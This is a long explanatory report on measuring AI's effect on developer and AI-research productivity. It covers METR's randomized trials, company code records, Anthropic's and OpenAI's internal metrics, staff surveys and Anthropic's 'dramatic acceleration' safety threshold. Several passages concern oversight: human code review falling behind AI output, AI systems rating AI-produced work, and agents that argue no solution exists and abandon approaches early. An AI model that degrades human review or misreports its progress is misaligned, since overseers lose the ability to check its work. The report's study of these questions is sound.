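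Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, put their finished work through the project's normal review and reported how long they had spent. METR paid them $150 an hour.

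The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the data are hard to reconcile with a speedup but are consistent with a very small slowdown. The raw averages differ by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty because random assignment happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' predictions.

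AI tends to write longer code, so a trial that measures productivity in lines of code can overstate how much AI helps. METR's trial guarded against this by having developers define their tasks before the coin flip. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI. Since the work also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly a quarter more code per actual hour but got less done. Kwa later compared completed tasks for the ten developers who had some with AI and some without, and estimated that the tasks done with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines.

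### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After months of measured work, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists expecting savings of 39% and 54 machine learning experts expecting 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, as their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how much AI changed their speed. A 20% saving would mean working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, and they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

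This is the main experimental reason to distrust surveys in which staff at AI companies estimate their own speedup. If they made the same error, a reported speedup of 2 would be about 1.3. But nobody has shown that the same factor applies to other people or to larger gains. It is easier to mistake a small slowdown for a small speedup than to believe wrongly that a week's work took an hour.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

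- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project does things.

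The screen recordings fit this account. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle for somewhat longer.

Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed to the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used it before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues did not rule out this explanation, and they warned that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any subgroup.

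Three of the five explanations depend on the kind of project, and much of the code in AI research belongs to a different kind. A researcher who writes a new script to test an idea doesn't have to fit it into a million lines of existing code or satisfy a strict reviewer. Becker and colleagues said their results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a change to the projects in the study, though it left out documentation and tests.

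### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Between them the 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR used the same method but cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) published these estimates in February, alongside the one from the first trial:

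| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time, so both new estimates are speedups. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, described the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", presumably by misreading the 18% as another slowdown. Denicola's essay on the first trial adds to the confusion by using minus signs for a slowdown. Others overstated the result by announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had called the data too compromised for reliable results. Both new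 confidence intervals include zero.

The evidence that AI's effect on developers' speed improved between the two trials is a little stronger than the evidence that AI sped them up in the second. If the estimates for the first trial and for the returning developers are independent, the effect improved by a factor of about 1.45, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.05 to 2. This calculation is rough because the ten returning developers may have slowed down less in the first trial than the full group of 16.

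METR distrusts the data mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This can hide a speedup. If AI would save a developer 10% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four, it would save her 26% overall. But if she submits only the first six, the trial measures 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It also thinks the pay cut made the problem worse.

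Other faults are harder to correct for:

- Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken.
- Some were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI. One finished none of them.
- Some produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task to suit it. Time saved on a task that matters less is worth less.

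TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to look for the larger gains that might be missing. AI produced a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, and 25% for the developer who gained most. AI did help more where developers expected it to, but the gains were still modest. This makes it less likely that leaving out a few similar tasks hid a very large average speedup. It can't rule out large gains on tasks like the 20-hour one, which never entered the data.

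METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its trial was only "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It still had no replacement trial by July 2026, when Kwa wrote that developers' preference for using AI had ruled one out. METR had meanwhile turned to a survey (METR, 2026). The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

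### Other trials

Earlier trials had found larger gains. Peng and colleagues had 95 freelance programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, needed 56% less time. Becker and colleagues point out that this is an unusual programming task and AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training. In a company trial by Paradis and colleagues, AI cut task time by 21%. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports that this effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the programmers' skill and familiarity with the task.

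The largest experiments, by Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The gains were concentrated among junior developers, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no speedup. That fits METR's first trial, which tested only such developers. But Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, and a developer can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

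Such studies measure different outcomes, so averaging them all wouldn't give a general figure for AI's effect. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't yet support a simple answer for every setting.

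A small trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work closer to research. People tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning and social science papers from their code and data, with or without an AI agent. The agent more than halved the time they needed. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI were unfinished at the three-hour limit, while every attempt with AI finished in time.

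Reproducing a paper is research work, but it suits AI unusually well because someone else has already chosen the question and written the code, and the published result shows whether the attempt worked. The best agents working alone scored between 97% and 100% on Nadgir and colleagues' benchmark of similar tasks.

### Optimising code and choosing experiments

AI companies also test how well their models do pieces of research without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing all correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times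 as fast.

This is strong evidence that AI has become much better at optimising code. But the figure of 52 measures the program's speed, not a researcher's, and it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers at an AI company have already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains its main models. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speedup in real training and recommends using it only to compare models with one another and with people. The task is also ideal for trial and error, because the AI can time each version and immediately see whether it is faster.

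In a harder test from April 2026, human researchers and Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

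Anthropic has also tried to test research taste. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

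These cases favour the AI, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20%. At win rates of 64% and 20%, AI would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. The test is evidence that the models improved over time, but not that they have better research taste than Anthropic's staff.

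### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects that had no score to optimise. They took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers because neither paper was public. Each paper's own authors graded the results.

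Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and additional money for chips. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

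The authors still judged both papers clear rejections, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no solution existed and never changed course in the 110 hours it had left. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers weren't good enough, the agents added caveats. They finished with more than half of their AI budgets unspent.

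Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in that company's own software and saw most of the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model or setup. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan further runs with newer models.

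The rejections are evidence against full automation of research in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about speedups before full automation, because a company can benefit from an agent that does all the engineering even if a person has to choose the experiments and notice when an approach has failed. An agent that needed no help with code for six days could save that person a lot of time.

Anthropic argues that most progress in AI research is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI that excels at well-defined tasks can speed up most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended questions like the ones in their test.

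### From task speedups to a progress multiplier

METR's trials measured task speedups in open-source programming. None of the experiments here measured a progress multiplier, so the table uses Kwa's conversion, assuming coding is half of research, to show the multiplier each result would imply if all coding in AI research sped up by the same amount.

| Result | Speed with AI | Implied progress multiplier |
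|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| METR, new developers | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| METR, returning developers | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| METR, returning developers, top of the interval | 1.61 | 1.14 |
| Nadgir and colleagues | about 2 | 1.21 |

The same conversion can also be used to calculate how much faster coding must be to produce a given multiplier. The AI 2027 forecast started from a multiplier of about 1.1 in April 2025, which would require coding to go 1.4 times as fast. METR's trial from those months does not support that figure, though researchers at AI companies may have gained more than maintainers of old software projects did. The scenario's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026 would require coding to go about 4.4 times as fast. No randomized trial has found a gain close to that size, but METR's follow-up missed the developers and tasks most likely to show one.

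The implied multipliers could be too low for other reasons. AI may help researchers read papers, plan experiments or interpret results, which the conversion doesn't count. Employees of AI companies also have early access to new models and more practice with them. But the multipliers could also be too high, because researchers may spend part of the time they save on work of little value, and a gain on one kind of task, such as reproducing papers, may not extend to all coding.

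Anthropic's 52-fold result doesn't belong in the table because it measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Finding the task speedup would require measuring how long a researcher takes to reach the same program speed with and without Claude. By Amdahl's law, even a huge task speedup would have a limited effect on overall research speed, since optimising code is a small part of research.

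### The missing trial

A trial that measured the multiplier directly would randomly assign half of the participating research groups to work without AI for several months. Each group would have the same number of comparable researchers and the same chips. The organisers would then compare how far each group had reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. This would count everything that single-task trials leave out, including choosing experiments and waiting for them to run.

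No one has published such a trial, perhaps because it would need many research groups and would slow the ones that gave up AI. Research progress depends partly on luck, so groups would differ even with identical tools. If their progress typically varied by about 40%, then by a standard calculation the trial would need about 75 groups on each side to have a good chance of detecting a multiplier of 1.2, and about 15 on each side for a multiplier of 1.5. But with a larger multiplier, the groups without AI would lose more progress. At 1.5, a group that gave up AI for six months would make only as much progress as it could have made in four months with AI, and few companies would accept that while competing with others.

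Groups within one company also share code and discoveries, so groups without AI would still benefit from the work of groups with it. And people who lose AI after relying on it may work more slowly than people who never had it, which would exaggerate the speedup. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR has proposed more practical designs, such as running shorter experiments with higher pay or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on either all tasks or none, which would stop developers from withholding individual tasks. But more developers might then refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting a small effect. All of these designs would still measure only programming, which is one part of AI research.

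Kirgis and colleagues' method could be adapted to get closer to research. Organisers could give an unpublished question to several small teams of researchers instead of to an agent alone, randomly choose which teams may use AI, and have the original authors grade the results without knowing which teams used it. If every team had equal time and chips, this would test judgement and engineering together. It would still measure progress on one paper rather than at a whole company, and each question would occupy several skilled teams for weeks.

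## Company records and staff reports

Software companies log every change their programmers make to the code. The logs cover hundreds of people over several years, including the period when developers would no longer work without AI for a trial. But companies don't choose at random who gets the AI, so researchers have to separate its effect from everything else that changed at the company in the same months. AI companies have also begun to publish records of their own research, and some ask their staff how much more they get done with AI.

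### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the product, usually after colleagues review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

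The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none that month, rose 2.31-fold. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. If a developer's output rises by 40% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a 27% increase (1.4 / 1.1 = 1.27). This estimate is reliable only if both groups' output would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

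The preferred estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as the developer used it more. With a looser allowance for company-wide changes, the estimate is 1.72. Two other methods compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, and average the gain over all the months since adoption. They give increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate the gain because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as something that would have happened anyway.

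The records can't fully establish how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models, because in early 2026 most developers were using AI more every month while Anthropic was releasing better models. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Heavy use may also be partly a result of high output, since people who produce more code accumulate more AI-written code.

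These developers don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the extra code, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired mistakes that AI had introduced.

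The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers working on large, mature projects. New research code probably has more in common with the newer repositories. But He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories.

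### The queue for review

The company's reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% before the target to 68% by the end, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Even with automated review, pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse, though this measure misses many kinds of defect.

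The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

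Skipping review may be riskier in research than in ordinary software. Customers complain when a product breaks, but a bug in an experiment can produce a wrong answer that looks like a finding. A team that skips review could therefore run more experiments each week but learn less from each one.

### From code to products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of these later stages. It combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on which AI tools they used. It matched developers who adopted a tool with others who hadn't, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

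The study measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own raised it to 180%. But developers with all three kinds of tool started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. The gap is wider when output is counted in lines of code. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports 741% more code but only 20% more releases, and Quartz (2026) links the 741% to the interactive tools.

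The 180% could be too high as a measure of AI's effect. Developers may adopt a tool because they are about to start a busy project. Matching developers on their past behaviour can't correct for this, because the difference begins when they adopt the tool. Agents may also save their changes more often than people do. The 30% could be too low, because projects started with AI's help may not have reached their first release yet.

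Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. People still have to decide what to build, check it and publish it, and AI does little to speed up these steps. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at only 0.25. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with this elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, multiplying one input by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of that input would raise output by only 26%.

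Kwa's conversion from coding uplift to a progress multiplier gives a similar result. If AI made coding 2.8 times as productive, research would go 1.33 times as fast. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the bottlenecks are quite different. Kwa's conversion includes a shortage of chips for experiments, which most app developers don't have to worry about.

Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total app use. People have limited time for apps, so a new one often takes users from another. The lack of growth in use matters less for AI research, because a better training method helps the company that finds it even if the company gains no users.

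### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies more often report what share of their code AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Both figures are the companies' own, and Google's "new" code isn't necessarily the same as Anthropic's "merged" code. In the public repositories that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI by the end of the study period, but this method misses AI use that leaves no trace.

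The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up work. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code by autumn 2025, but staff reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them only 20% to 40% faster. In a separate post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

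The next table shows four teams whose coding took 100 hours before they had AI. AI now writes 80% of each team's lines of code. The last column uses Kwa's conversion.

| What the AI's code replaces | Hours the same work takes now | Coding uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: people write as much as before, and AI adds four lines of little value for each of theirs | 100 | 1 | 1 |
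| Routine code that took 10 hours by hand and takes 5 with AI | 95 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Code that took 80 hours by hand and takes 30 with AI | 50 | 2 | 1.21 |
| Code that took 80 hours by hand and takes 5 with AI | 25 | 4 | 1.46 |

The multiplier could be higher than any of these if the extra code were valuable, for example if it let a team run better experiments that it would never have had time to write. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how long people would have taken to do the AI's part, how long they now spend instructing and checking the AI, and how valuable the extra code is. Neither company's headline figure includes any of this.

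### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, from no AI involvement (AL0) to AI that works without any human in the loop (AL5). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the two definitions that matter most:

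- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI assess work that AI produced, and the lack of any standard method.

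A change from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error, unless the raters' standards also changed. But it doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. Suppose the tasks in that 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. Researchers could then do 1.35 times as much, and research would go 1.18 times as fast after allowing for scarce chips with Greenblatt's exponent. This estimate leaves out any time AI saves on tasks where it only collaborates, which could add a lot.

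The gain could also be close to zero. Suppose people do 100 units of work, as before, and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Claude then leads 35 out of 135 units, which is again 26%. Someone discussing such surveys on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

### OpenAI's research intern

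OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that, by the company's own measurements, it had one. Such an intern works on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, and can handle some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

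OpenAI's data show that AI agents still need a fair amount of human help with research. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

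An agent that needs help can still save time. If a researcher spends one hour instructing, correcting and checking an agent on a task that would take eight hours by hand, the task speedup is 8. But if half of the attempts fail and the researcher then does the task by hand, the average task takes five hours and the speedup is only 1.6. OpenAI's success and intervention rates would therefore be much more useful for estimating speed if the company also published how many hours its researchers spend on each attempt.

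In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A slow agent adds more to the total than a fast one doing the same task.

The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. A chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, a tradeoff that ordinary software companies don't face.

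The records that measure research more directly are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025. Researchers asked for less technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions, which suggests that agents had removed a source of delay. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but it doesn't expect the overall pace to rise as fast as these measures do, and it gives no progress multiplier.

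### What staff report

In surveys, staff at least estimate the right quantity, which is how much more they get done with AI than they would without it. The table gives the main results from Anthropic, where 1 means no gain.

| Date | Model | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | median 1.25 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | heavy users | median 2, mean above 3 |
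| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | median about 4 |
| mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | staff answering informal Slack polls | about 6 |
| October 2026 | the best unreleased model | staff answering informal Slack polls | about 12 |

The March result comes from gentic.news. The last two come from a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes both of those results.

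The upward trend is hard to explain unless the models became more useful, but the exact values deserve little trust. Each row covers a different group of people, and some rows give a median while others give an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. People also misjudge their own speed, as METR's first trial found. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the Slack polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's gain.

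METR had criticised an earlier survey on similar grounds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

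The review also found that Anthropic had considered the effects of fully automating research in its argument, but had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before then. METR repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make.

A Redwood Research analysis from late 2025 helps in judging whether the answers are plausible. It worked out what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast of AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners by early 2027 to come true. On that timeline, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September. Redwood Research gave the forecast around a 6% chance. Anthropic's staff have since reported gains well ahead of that schedule. Either staff overstate their gains,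 or full automation of research is much closer than most forecasters think. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a later Redwood Research post, says its author would "radically shorten" his timelines if the survey were right.

### From staff productivity to overall progress

Even an accurate survey wouldn't measure the pace of AI progress, because chips limit how much a more productive researcher can achieve. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a staff productivity uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research thinks this is much too high and guesses that progress would double if everyone did their work about five times as fast. By its reading, the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Model is about eight times.

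If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, each of these estimates determines the power, and the survey answers then imply the following rates of overall progress:

| Source of the estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Progress if uplift is 4 | Progress if uplift is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| AI Futures Model | about 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Redwood Research | about 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

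The choice of conversion matters as much as tripling the survey answer, since Anthropic's conversion gives the same result for an uplift of 12 as the AI Futures Model's gives for an uplift of 4. Another reason the figures are probably too high is that the two lower estimates assume people do everything faster. A researcher who produces four times as much by running several agents in parallel speeds up progress less than one who does everything four times as fast. If staff overstate their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's study did, an answer of 4 becomes 2.7, and the three results in the middle column fall to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5.

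### The test for a doubling

These conversions also matter for safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic assesses this by checking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It compares how fast its models' scores on a capability index are rising with how fast they rose in the past, and considers how much of any increase AI could have caused. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported that it saw no such doubling.

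That finding is much weaker than a finding of no speedup. A pace 1.8 times as fast as before would not meet the threshold, nor would a doubling that lasted only a few months or came from a larger supply of chips. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

Anthropic's threshold also applies to overall progress, not just algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is half of the total, a progress multiplier of 1.8 makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. The multiplier would have to reach 3 before overall progress doubled, and *AI 2027* gives that value to Agent-2, two months before AI automates coding in the scenario. A company could therefore stay below Anthropic's threshold while exactly on the scenario's path.

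Speedups below the threshold still change forecasts considerably. A milestone five years away would arrive 17 months sooner if the overall pace were 1.4 times as fast, and more than two years sooner if it were 1.8 times as fast.

Later estimates came closer to the threshold. Anthropic reported an acceleration factor of 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae. METR's November report, which also included unreleased models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

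Whether this crosses the threshold depends on how strictly one reads the threshold. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than a doubling. Over METR's full range, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

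### Incentives

The companies have reasons to exaggerate these gains and reasons to play them down. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR's report came out, and investors will pay more for a company whose products help build their successors. Both companies have also argued for regulation, and large gains support that argument. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its account of faster research while its chief scientist was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

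A company that crosses its own safety threshold comes under pressure to add safeguards or slow down. Anthropic could advertise a fourfold gain in productivity from the Mythos Preview survey, while its unusually demanding conversion of productivity into progress kept the estimated gain in progress far below a doubling. Both results were convenient for Anthropic, but this doesn't show that it chose the conversion for that reason, and nobody outside the company has enough data to settle which conversion is right.

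Disclosures that a company would rather not make deserve more weight. OpenAI weakened its announcement by publishing how often people had to step in. Anthropic let METR examine data on unreleased models and publish a conclusion that put the company near or past its threshold.

But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the most direct evidence yet on how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company.

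## Whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Most AI models have public benchmark scores, so outsiders can look for a speedup without access to a company's records. If AI makes research much faster, models should improve faster too. But a useful gain in research may barely change the overall pace. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 1.5 on algorithmic progress for early 2026. If algorithmic progress is half of all progress, that makes AI progress as a whole only 25% faster.

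### How large a speedup the data could reveal

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's 50% time horizon are the two series that go back far enough to compare with the past. The table starts from their recent rates, 14 points a year for the index and a doubling time of four months for the time horizon. It shows what these rates would become if AI began to help with research and both measures rose in proportion to overall progress.

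| Progress multiplier | Overall pace | Index points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
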